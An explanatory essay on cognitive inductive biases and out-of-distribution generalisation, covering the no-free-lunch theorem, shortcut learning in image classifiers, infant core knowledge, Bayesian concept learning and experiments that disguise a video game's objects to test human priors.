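# Cognitive inductive biases and generalisation outside the training distribution

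## What is generalisation to a new situation, and why does it need an inductive bias?

Generalisation is the ability to give correct answers on cases that were not among the examples a learner has studied. A child who has met a dozen dogs recognises the next one, and a spam filter sorts messages written after it was trained. People also cope with cases quite unlike their past experience, such as driving on the other side of the road for the first time, whereas programs that learn from examples often fail when conditions differ from those of their training. One proposed explanation is that people bring a small set of useful assumptions to whatever they meet, for instance that the world consists of separate objects. Researchers call such assumptions cognitive inductive biases. Goyal and Bengio (2020) give the fullest version of this idea in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level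 Cognition*, arguing that neural networks would handle new conditions better if their designers built in more of these assumptions.

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that even though the sun has risen every day so far, it does not logically follow that it will rise tomorrow. Past experience alone does not determine what will happen in a new case, so a person, animal or machine that predicts it correctly must draw on something else as well. This is why generalisation is central to theories of intelligence. François Chollet, who designed a well-known set of puzzles for AI systems, even defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

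### Four ways for a case to be new

A distribution is a source of examples, described by how probable each kind of example is. If $x$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is its correct answer, the distribution factors as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how probable each input is and $p(y \mid x)$ is how probable each answer is for that input. A learner studies examples from the training distribution and is later tested on examples from the test distribution. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation program that learns from United Nations documents. New UN documents are in-distribution for this program, while requests from ordinary users, with their slang and unusual sentence lengths, are out-of-distribution (OOD). Even a change in how often certain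 words occur is enough to make the requests OOD.

Simple images can illustrate the different kinds of novelty. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to name the shape in images that vary in shape, colour, background and size, with three values for each and so 81 combinations. The mildest novelty is a new image drawn from the same distribution as the training images. The distribution of inputs can also change while the rule linking inputs to answers stays the same. For example, a heart is still a heart when it is blurred or placed on a new background. Here $p(x)$ shifts and $p(y \mid x)$ does not, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of work on language, calls "covariate shift".

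A cue may also stop predicting the answer. For example, most red drawings in training may be squares, while at test colour is unrelated to shape. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) calls this a spurious correlation, which occurs when two attributes are correlated in the training distribution but not in the test distribution. Finally, the test may contain combinations of familiar parts that had zero probability in training, such as a blue square when the training drawings were all red squares and blue hearts.

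Real shifts usually mix these two kinds. If every red drawing in training is a square, then colour fails as a cue to the shape of a red heart, and that combination also had zero probability in training. *OoD-Bench* (2021) separately measures shifts that introduce inputs from outside the training range and shifts that only change probabilities within a shared range, and finds that existing test sets contain varying amounts of each.

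An image classifier can make many more errors when the scene changes. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on animal pictures from ten fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of the animals photographed on other days at the same ten places, and 41.04% at new places in the same region with the same species. Cropping each picture to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The rate was still more than twice as high at the new places, so scenery cannot explain all of the increase. Lighting, camera angle and distance also change from site to site.

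### Why every learner needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave "bias" its technical meaning in his 1980 paper "The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations". Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples. The term does not imply prejudice or error. A bias may lie in the range of functions a program can represent, the procedure that searches among them, or an explicit prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data are observed.

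A small example shows that every learner needs an inductive bias. A lamp is wired to three switches, which have eight possible settings. The lamp can be lit or dark at each setting, so there are $2^8 = 256$ functions from settings to lamp states. Someone tries five settings. The lamp stays dark in all four settings where the first switch is down, and it lights when only the first switch is up. Three settings remain untried, so $2^3 = 8$ functions fit these observations.

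Learner A concludes that the lamp is lit exactly when the first switch is up, and answers "lit" for all three untried settings. Learner B concludes that the lamp is lit only when the first switch is up and the others are down, and answers "dark" for all three. Both rules fit all five observations.

| Untried settings at which the lamp in fact lights | Functions of this kind | Correct answers, learner A | Correct answers, learner B |
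|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| one | 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| two | 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| three | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Over the eight functions, each learner averages 1.5 correct answers out of 3, or 50%. Any other learner would do the same, because each untried setting is lit under four of the functions and dark under the other four. The general result is the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) restate it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Averaged over all yes/no problems, every learner scores 50% on the cases it has not seen, so a learner that does better than 50% on some problems must do worse on others.

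Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that choosing a bias because it worked on past problems is itself a learning problem, with the past problems as its examples. The same counting argument therefore applies, whether the bias comes from experience or from evolution. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that takes a number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. Each day the creatures receive a number, and only those whose function returns that same number survive. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those numbers correctly. But if all functions were equally common in the original population, a new number on day four kills all but one in 19 of the survivors, which is the chance rate. Selection can beat chance on new numbers only if some functions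 were more common than others from the start. They think this was true in biology, because molecules form simple computing arrangements more readily than complicated ones.

The standard reply to the theorem is that it averages over all possible functions equally, and nobody has reason to think that nature draws its problems that way. Nearly all of those functions have no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. For a string of random bits, the probability that some program shortens it by $k$ bits or more is at most $2^{1-k}$, so the chance of saving even 21 bits is at most about one in a million. Real datasets compress by far more than that. Patterns in different subjects also seem to have something in common. When the team rearranged tables of airline delays and advertisement clicks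 into images, networks designed for photographs could still learn from them and do provably better than chance.

If real problems lean towards simplicity, one broad bias towards simple answers may serve for a great many of them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, builds his account of neural networks on a bound of this kind:

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log \frac{1}{P(h)} + \log \frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

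Here $\hat{R}(h)$ is the share of the $n$ training examples that hypothesis $h$ gets wrong, $R(h)$ is the share of new examples it is expected to get wrong, and $P(h)$ is its prior probability. The inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose the prior favours short descriptions and gives a 1,000-bit rule a probability of $2^{-1000}$. With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the rule's error on new cases exceeds its training error by at most about six percentage points, regardless of the size of the network.

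This explains how learning can succeed in the world as it is, but it does not remove the bias. Simplicity depends on the language used for descriptions, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. Given that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, nearly everyone guesses that 0 goes to 0. The function $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$, with remainders taken after division by 19, fits the three observations equally well but sends 0 to 9.

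### Why changed conditions are harder

The bound above is guaranteed only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples.

Suppose a program learns to tell cows from camels, and in its training photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A cow detector and a grass detector would give the same answers on these photographs, and so have the same training error. They would also have the same test error on new photographs from the same source, so more of that data would not separate them. But they would disagree about a cow on a beach. Networks have a simplicity bias, which is a tendency to settle on simple functions that fit the data. Here that bias would favour the grass detector, since green is probably easier to compute than the outline of an animal.

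The example is based on a real case. Beery and colleagues gave pictures of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach", and none described the animal more specifically than "mammal". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule like detecting grass a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not under other conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. The training images could be classified by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position, because stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new images of the same sort but performed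 at chance when the shapes moved. Nothing in the training images showed that shape was the intended rule.

Animals do this too. Geirhos and his co-authors repeat an anecdote about laboratory rats that seemed to tell apart subtly different wall colours in a maze. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, but the experimenters later discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

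It matters a good deal whether the misleading cue ever fails in the training data. Arjovsky considers cows that stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Ten thousand cow pictures from the second country would include about a thousand on which the grass rule fails, so with unlimited data a model must come to rely on the animal's shape, which is always right. A large network trained on limited data may still rely mostly on the background. The difference between the countries is further evidence against the grass rule, since a link that varies from place to place is unlikely to be part of what makes an animal a cow. Using this evidence requires assuming that stable links will stay stable. Arjovsky concludes that OOD generalisation is unsolvable without some assumption about how the test and training data are related. His own measure is the worst expected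 error over a family of possible test distributions that somebody has to choose, such as cows and camels on grass and beaches in any proportion.

Much larger training sets have reduced this problem without ending it. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions from the web. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) used an image editor to place objects from 33 categories on 20 kinds of background, and found that CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some categories to more than 50 points for others. Part of it may come from the editing itself. The paper also traced CLIP's errors on ordinary photographs to regions of the image. The background accounted for only 9.1% of those errors, and confusion between similar categories was far more common. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence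 of a shortcut without a check of what the model relied on.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 cues that mislead models when they answer questions about pictures, such as an open umbrella in a sunny scene when the question is about the weather. OpenAI's o3 answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 50% of those with a misleading cue, where guessing would give about 41%. These figures exaggerate the everyday failure rate, because the team started from questions that another model had got wrong and kept those with a large gap in accuracy. They also date from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. But the weakness remains. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats learned links between objects and backgrounds as an important reason why these models report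 things that aren't in the picture.

### Hard biases, soft biases and data in disguise

A designer can use either a hard or a soft bias against the grass detector. A hard bias excludes some solutions, while a soft bias leaves every solution available but favours some over others. Convolutional networks, for many years the standard design for images, are the usual example of a hard bias. They apply the same small detectors at every position in the picture, so a pattern counts the same wherever it appears. Geirhos and colleagues note that such a network could not have used the position shortcut in the stars and moons example. The same restriction would be a handicap on a task where position matters.

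Wilson argues for soft biases, and his simplest case is fitting a curve. A hard bias would allow only polynomials of low degree. The soft version allows a high degree but adds a penalty to the fitting error,

$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$, so that higher powers cost more. If the data lie on a straight line, the higher coefficients go to zero. If the data twist, the higher powers earn their cost. Wilson compared a polynomial of degree 2, one of degree 15 and a penalised one of degree 15 on three problems, and the penalised version matched or beat the others at every size of training set. He reports a similar pattern for symmetry in neural networks. On molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate, a network with a soft preference for that symmetry did about as well as one with the symmetry built in, and where a symmetry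 held only approximately the soft version did much better.

Soft biases can fail when conditions change. In the cow problem, a mild preference for shape is enough to break an exact tie between shape and grass. But if grass fits the training set slightly better, perhaps because trees hide some of the cows, the data can override that preference, whereas a hard exclusion would still rule out grass.

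Goyal and Bengio describe an inductive bias as "training data in disguise", and the lamp example shows how much data a bias can replace. Each observation halves the number of functions that fit. Knowing in advance that the third switch does nothing leaves 16 of the 256 functions, so it replaces four observations. After the five observations, the same knowledge cuts the remaining functions from eight to two, so it replaces only two. After all eight settings have been observed, it replaces none. Goyal and Bengio likewise expect the advantage of even a good bias to shrink on very large datasets in practice. If the third switch does matter, a learner that has ruled this out will be wrong about at least one setting however much data it sees.

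Data can also take the place of an inductive bias. Building in convolution can make a network insensitive to position, but so can adding shifted copies of the training images. The cow problem shows that the data must be of the right kind. A few pictures of cows on a beach might replace a preference for shape, but more pictures of cows on grass will not, however many are added.

### Three tests of a cognitive bias

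If people handle new situations because they expect the world to consist of objects, they should do worse when that expectation is taken away. Showing that they have the expectation does not prove that they rely on it, since they might get their answers some other way. An experimenter cannot remove an expectation from an adult's head, but can alter a task so that the expectation no longer applies while the logic of the task stays the same. If people then do as well as before, their performance did not depend on the expectation.

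Adding the bias to a machine should also improve its performance when data, capacity and compute are held equal. This comparison is hard to arrange because a new component usually brings extra parameters and longer training, and its inventors tend to tune it more carefully than the baseline, any of which can raise a score. The improvement also has to appear under changed conditions. A bias that helps only on fresh examples from the training distribution may be useful, but it doesn't explain the human ability in question.

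The remaining test is whether more varied data alone would have produced the same gain, which is a strong alternative explanation. Jeon and colleagues compared 26 methods over more than 100,000 trained models, including several methods designed specifically to resist misleading cues or unfamiliar inputs. Simple augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, did best overall. Augmentation also relies on an assumption, because whoever distorts a picture and keeps its label has decided that the distortion does not matter. An assumption can therefore enter through the data, with no special machinery in the network.

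Yang and colleagues obtained a larger effect from examples alone. They trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7b, further on pictures with a variety of misleading cues, then tested it on cues not included in that training. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but it got about 14% worse on ordinary questions. It may have learned to look at the whole scene, as the team suggests, or learned that the obvious answer is usually wrong.

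## What do people assume when they meet something new?

Researchers need to know that people make an assumption before they can take it away from them or build it into a machine. Most of these assumptions are unconscious, so asking people about them does not help much. Psychologists have instead watched what surprises babies and studied how adults generalise when they have too few examples to determine the answer. One team disguised a video game piece by piece and timed how long people took to finish it.

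### Core knowledge in infants

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants begin with a few separate systems for understanding the world, which she calls core knowledge. *Core knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) listed four, for objects, actions, number and space, and suggested a fifth for social partners. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) lists six: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Each system consists of a few abstract expectations. For example, infants expect objects to be solid and move along continuous paths, and agents to pursue goals efficiently. The expectations about objects don't depend on colour or function, so they apply equally to a grape, a car or something the baby has never seen.

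Most of the evidence comes from looking times. Babies look less and less at an event that repeats, and look longer again when they notice a change. Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod with a block covering its middle. Once the babies were looking less, the experimenters removed the block to reveal either one whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. If the rod had been still, the babies looked equally long at both. If its two ends had moved back and forth together, they looked longer at the two pieces, as though they had expected a single rod. They seem to assume that surfaces that move together belong to one object.

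Xu and Carey's experiment with ten-month-olds shows how narrow this knowledge is. A toy duck and a child's shoe appeared one at a time from opposite sides of a screen. An adult would expect two objects behind the screen, but the infants were no more surprised by one than by two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different but didn't use the difference to work out how many objects there were. When there were two screens and nothing was seen crossing the gap between them, infants did expect two objects, since a single object would have had to cross the gap in view.

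Experiments on agents and number follow a similar plan. Three-month-olds watched a hand reach over a barrier to touch an object, which lit up on contact. When the barrier was gone, they looked longer if the hand still took a roundabout path. In a test of subtraction, six-month-olds saw ten objects disappear behind a screen and five come out. They looked longer if the screen rose to reveal ten. Their sense of number is approximate, and it is coarser at birth. Newborns can match 12 objects to 12 syllables when the alternative is four, but fail when the choice is between four and eight.

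To study how people find their way in a new place, Hermer and Spelke hid a toy in a rectangular room and turned toddlers around with their eyes closed until they were disoriented. The toddlers then used the distances and directions of the walls to decide where to search. They ignored a brightly coloured wall, although they could have used it to work out exactly where the toy was. Rats do the same. Adults use the coloured wall if there is one. In a bare room, many adults said that they had guessed, yet they searched only the corners that matched the room's geometry. This suggests that adults can still use geometry without knowing it.

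Looking times are an indirect measure, and a baby may look longer at an event just because it is more interesting. Spelke raises this objection to a well-known finding that infants look more at a puppet that helps another up a hill, since the helper also ends a dull run of failures. A four-month-old has also had four months to watch things move, and may have learned about objects that way. Newly hatched chicks and newborn babies pass some of the tests of object knowledge, which is better evidence that part of it is innate. However, newborns perceived the half-hidden rod as whole only when it moved in rapid jumps.

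### The number game

Looking times can reveal an expectation, but they give little idea of how a person would combine it with new evidence. The leading account of that uses Bayes' rule. If $h$ is a hypothesis and $X$ is the set of examples seen so far, then

$$p(h \mid X) = \frac{p(X \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(X \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

Here $p(h)$ is the prior, and $p(X \mid h)$ is the likelihood, meaning how probable these examples would be if $h$ were true. The posterior, $p(h \mid X)$, is how probable $h$ is given the examples. The denominator is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

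The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum tested this account with a guessing game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers up to 100 according to a hidden rule. The player sees a few accepted numbers, chosen at random, and has to say which others the program would accept. After seeing only 16, people make vague guesses, since 17 is close to it, 6 shares a digit with it, and 32 is also a power of two. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people settle on the powers of two. Hardly anyone chooses the even numbers, although all four numbers are even as well.

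Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, works through the arithmetic. If the program picks at random from the numbers that fit its rule, each of them has probability one divided by how many there are. There are six powers of two in the range (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and 50 even numbers. The ratio of the two likelihoods is therefore

$$\frac{(1/6)^4}{(1/50)^4} = \left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^4 \approx 4{,}800.$$

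Four powers of two in a row would be very unlikely if the rule were "even numbers". The first example favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by only about 8 to 1, but each later example multiplies that ratio by the same amount. A person can therefore become nearly certain of the rule after four examples, without seeing a number that the program rejects.

The calculation itself assumes that the examples come from the numbers the rule accepts. Suppose somebody instead picks numbers at random from the whole range and labels each one "yes" or "no". The rule then doesn't affect which numbers are picked, so four powers of two are equally surprising whatever the rule is. Murphy considers a learner who reasons this way about three rules: powers of two, even numbers and all numbers. If the three start out equally probable, this learner still gives 87 a one-in-three chance of being accepted, and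 seeing more powers of two will never lower it.

Priors have played no part so far, but they become essential with a rule such as "powers of two except 32". This rule covers only five numbers, so its likelihood is higher than that of "powers of two" by $(6/5)^4$, or about 2 to 1. A learner who gave these two rules and "even numbers" equal priors would put the chance that the program accepts 32 at only about one in three. If the rule with the exception starts out a thousand times less probable than the others, the chance rises to 99.8%. That factor of a thousand has to come from the prior, because the four examples favour the rule with the exception. Every further power of two other than 32 would slightly favour it again. Only seeing that the program accepts 32 would rule it out, and that is what the learner is trying to predict.

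Background knowledge also enters through priors. Murphy gives the example of the series 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If the numbers come from an arithmetical rule, 400 probably belongs and 1183 probably doesn't. If they are healthy cholesterol levels, the reverse is probably true.

Tenenbaum's full model has 5,090 hypotheses, of which 40 are arithmetical rules and 5,050 are ranges such as "16 to 23". It reproduces the finding that people follow a rule after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, but accept any nearby number after seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20. The fit is impressive, but less so than it looks, because Tenenbaum drew the hypotheses from people's judgements of how similar numbers are and chose by hand to give two thirds of the prior probability to the arithmetical rules. An average rule therefore starts out about 250 times as probable as an average range. Critics of Bayesian models object to this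 freedom in choosing priors. The game is good evidence that people prefer some rules before they see any examples, but weaker evidence about which rules they prefer.

### Assumptions learned from earlier categories

A prior may come from experience. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) starts from an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each bag is all black or all white. They then draw one black marble from a new bag and conclude that the rest are black too. One marble would normally be poor evidence, but it is enough here because they hold a more general belief that every bag in the stack contains marbles of one colour. Goodman called such a belief an overhypothesis.

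The model learns about individual bags and about bags in general at the same time. It has two general quantities. The first, $\beta$, is the average share of black marbles across the stack. The second, $\alpha$, is small if each bag tends towards a single colour and large if every bag is a similar mixture. After one black marble from a new bag, the expected share of black marbles in that bag is

$$\frac{\alpha\beta + 1}{\alpha + 1}.$$

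With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, their average values before any learning, this gives 0.75. After ten all-black and ten all-white bags, $\alpha$ has shrunk and the model's estimate is 0.99. If the earlier bags were all mixtures, about a quarter black, then $\alpha$ is large and one marble changes the estimate very little. With $\alpha = 20$, for example, the estimate is 0.29.

People make the same distinction. Nisbett and his colleagues asked participants to imagine meeting one member of the Barratos, an invented island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. The participants concluded that nearly all Barratos were brown but that far fewer were obese, explaining that skin colour is uniform within a tribe and body weight is not. Kemp and colleagues reproduced these answers by giving their model 20 tribes they had invented to fit that pattern. The match shows that such experience would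 be enough to produce the belief, but not whether the participants acquired it that way.

The model also predicts which experience teaches most. If a learner draws 64 marbles from single-colour bags, drawing two from each of 32 bags gives the strongest evidence that bags in general are uniform. Drawing 32 from each of two bags gives a lot of information about those two but little about the next one, and drawing one from each of 64 bags gives none about uniformity. The model's estimates are sometimes more certain for bags in general than for any single bag sampled. An assumption that appears early in childhood, such as the expectation that things with the same name have the same shape, may therefore be learned.

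But the model's designers built in some of its assumptions. They fixed in advance how probable each value of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ was, and they chose colour as a feature to track. Another layer could learn those things, but that layer would need assumptions too. Kemp and colleagues accept that some overhypotheses must be innate. They hope the ones at the top can be simple and general enough for this to be plausible.

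### Continuing a curve

The marble model had only a few colours to choose from, but many everyday relationships are between continuous quantities, such as how far a driver presses the pedal of a rental car and how fast it accelerates. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of observations. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reviews how people learn such relationships. People learn straight lines more easily than curves, and rising lines more easily than falling ones. Relationships that change direction are harder still. In one experiment by Byun, people's average error was .18 for a line, .28 for a quadratic curve and .68 for a cyclic one.

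These assumptions have the most influence when people extrapolate, or predict values outside the range they have seen. Their predictions tend to follow a straight line through zero with a positive slope. When people were trained on part of a quadratic curve, their average predictions fell between the true curve and a straight line extended from the nearest points.

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky revealed this preference with chains of learners. The first person studied some points and then made predictions, which became the training data for the next person, and so on. Each chain began with a rising line, a falling line, a U-shape or random points, but later learners tended to end up at the same rising line, with a slope of one and an intercept of zero. The influence of the original data fades over the generations, leaving the expectation that the learners share. Falling lines often persisted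 for a while first, so people evidently find them plausible too.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people fit a rule, such as a line, or simply assume that similar inputs have similar outputs. Lucas and colleagues show that the two can be the same thing. Suppose that a learner expects a line $y = a + bx$, and that the priors on $a$ and $b$ are independent normal distributions with mean zero and variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. The outputs at two inputs $x$ and $x'$ then have covariance

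$$\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2\,x x'.$$

A learner who starts from this measure of how outputs go together will make the same predictions as one who starts from a line. Another common measure depends only on the distance between inputs and falls to zero as that distance grows. It produces smooth curves that fit well between known points, but far from those points its predictions return gradually to the overall average. The two measures can therefore give very similar predictions inside the training range but completely different ones outside it.

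People's preference for straight lines is a soft bias, since they can continue quite complicated patterns if they see all the points at once on a graph. They also seem to favour smooth and predictable functions. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models expect rougher functions, although its method tends to exaggerate that roughness.

People may expect linear relationships because many relationships in the world are roughly linear. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) used a language model to generate realistic function-learning problems. About 75% of the functions were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic, and most of the lines rose from near zero. This closely matches what people expect. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so the match could reflect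 what people find worth writing about as well as how the world is.

### Taking the assumptions out of a video game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested whether people rely on such assumptions when they tackle something new. They changed how a game looked but kept its structure the same. The player moves a figure across platforms and up ladders, avoids an enemy and some spikes, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Players were told only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. A different group of 120 people played each version.

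| Version of the game | Mean time (minutes) | Mean deaths | Distinct positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meaning masked: objects become plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meaning reversed: enemy looks like a coin, ladder like fire | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among identical decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Texture hides which surfaces can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
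| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| All these object cues masked | about 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

The players' routes help to explain the delays. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people reached the key first. Players could still see that the blocks were separate things and went to investigate them. Adding decoys took that strategy away and added another 3.4 minutes, more than the 2.5 minutes added when the objects first became plain blocks. Dubey and colleagues conclude that specific knowledge about keys or spikes matters less than the general assumptions that distinct objects are worth exploring and that things which look alike behave alike.

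The 20-minute figure is probably too low. There was a 30-minute limit, and so many people gave up that the team raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing. Many of those who finished said they could only do it by memorising the layout.

People might play a disguised game more slowly because it is harder to see, whatever they assume about it. To check this, the team tested a learning agent, a program that starts with no knowledge of games and learns by trial and error, on a simpler pair of games that differed only in their textures. People needed about 3,000 key presses for the normal version and 6,500 for the disguised one, whereas the agent needed about 4 million for either. The team then masked the cues in the simple game one at a time. The agent did not slow down significantly when they hid the objects' meaning, added decoys or disguised the walkable surfaces. It took nearly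 twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because it used a convolutional network, which has a built-in bias towards treating things that look alike as similar. The comparisons are imperfect because the full game was too hard for the agents of the time and the averages include only runs in which the agent succeeded.

So people depend on these assumptions, at least in this game, but the masked assumptions explain only part of their advantage. With the textures disguised, people still needed about 600 times fewer actions than the agent. They still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a figure left and that games have goals, and they may also be better at learning from each attempt. People can also plan ahead in unfamiliar games. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) asked 238 people to judge board games drawn from a set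 of 121 new ones, and concludes that they do so by imagining quick, shallow rounds of play.

Assumptions can also make people perform worse. Dubey and colleagues built a small game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal, and reaching her ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the human players.

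These results don't show where the assumptions come from. Dubey and colleagues point out that the assumptions that mattered most in the game also appear earliest in infancy. Babies treat objects as distinct wholes by about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. This is suggestive, but the ranking has only a few items. In another version of the game, turning the whole screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the mean time to about three minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had about the same effect, and since nobody is born with expectations about arrow keys, a large slowdown doesn't show that an assumption is innate. The players were adults recruited online, and many of them had presumably played similar games before. *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (2024) also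 notes that designers refined classic games so that people of any age or language could understand them, which makes familiar assumptions more useful there than they might be elsewhere.

Recent work with AI models shows that training data can supply some of the same expectations. *Reason to Play* (2026) describes a single run of one language model, DeepSeek V3.2, playing a game with no explanation of the rules. The model first produced about 12,000 characters of reasoning, largely to work out which object it controlled. Later an object labelled GOLD killed it, and it wrote that the name had suggested treasure. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) provides experimental evidence, using a method adapted from Dubey and colleagues. A vision-language model, trained on pictures and text, selected which past experiences a game-playing agent should learn from again. The researchers then changed the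 pictures shown to this model, for example by drawing keys as lava or replacing every object with an abstract pattern, but left the game and the agent's own view unchanged. The agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often. The model had learned its helpful expectations about keys and doors in training.

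## Do those assumptions explain human generalisation, or does experience?

The disguised video game showed that adults rely on assumptions about objects, but not where they got them. Some assumptions must be there from the start, since a learner without any would do no better than chance. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) note in *Computational origins of shape perception* that nativists and empiricists both accept this. Nativists think that genes supply specific content, such as content about objects, space or number, while empiricists think that genes supply only general-purpose ways of learning and that the content comes from experience. If experience supplies the content, better data may do more than extra built-in assumptions to help machines generalise as people do.

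### Structure from evolution

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that animals function so soon after birth because evolution has already shaped much of their behaviour. A colt walks within hours, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador describes evolution as a slow outer loop of learning that runs over generations, and each animal's lifetime as a short inner loop.

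The genome is far too small to specify a finished brain, however. The human genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ letters at two bits each, or $6 \times 10^9$ bits. A brain with $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^3$ connections per neuron has $10^{14}$ connections, and naming the target of each one takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. A complete wiring diagram would therefore need

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits},$$

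which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. It must contain rules for wiring instead, and Zador suspects that this bottleneck favours rules general enough to work on many tasks. Rats, for example, have brain cells that fire only in particular places. Pups form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but what goes into each map depends on the place.

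These examples show that a lot of behaviour is innate, but that doesn't explain how animals cope with novelty. A mouse that digs the same kind of burrow as its ancestors is solving a problem they also faced. The map-making rule is better evidence that innate rules help with novelty, because it works in places no rat has ever visited.

### Interpolation in a densely sampled world

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) emphasise experience in *Direct-fit to nature*. They suggest that the brain adjusts an enormous number of connections to fit an enormous number of observations, without learning the simple rules that produced them. Generalisation is then mostly interpolation, or filling the gaps between known cases. A driver who has braked at many speeds between 10 and 70 miles per hour can judge the stopping distance at 43 without knowing any physics. On this view, people rarely meet anything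 truly new because they have sampled the world so densely.

A simple bound shows when copying the answer from the nearest known case works. Suppose the correct answer never changes by more than $L$ per unit of input, and the learner has seen inputs spaced $d$ apart. Within the sampled range, the nearest known case is at most $d/2$ away, so the error is at most $Ld/2$. Beyond that range, the error can exceed this bound and keep growing with distance.

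The gaps also become harder to fill as the number of inputs rises. Three inputs with ten values each have 1,000 possible combinations, but 20 such inputs have $10^{20}$, more than anyone could observe in a lifetime. Direct fit can therefore work only if real scenes vary in relatively few ways and the brain learns which ones. Direct fit also assumes that similar inputs have similar answers, which is itself an inductive bias, though a much more general one than an expectation about objects.

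### Exploration and other people

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik gives children a more active role. She has long compared them to scientists who form theories and test them by trying things out, and she also stresses how much they learn from other people. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) discusses the limits of AI through three stories, about a golem, stone soup and a digital child. In the folk tale of stone soup, travellers claim to make soup from a stone while the villagers supply the real ingredients. Gopnik has used the tale before to argue that language models owe their abilities to the people who wrote their training text and corrected their answers.

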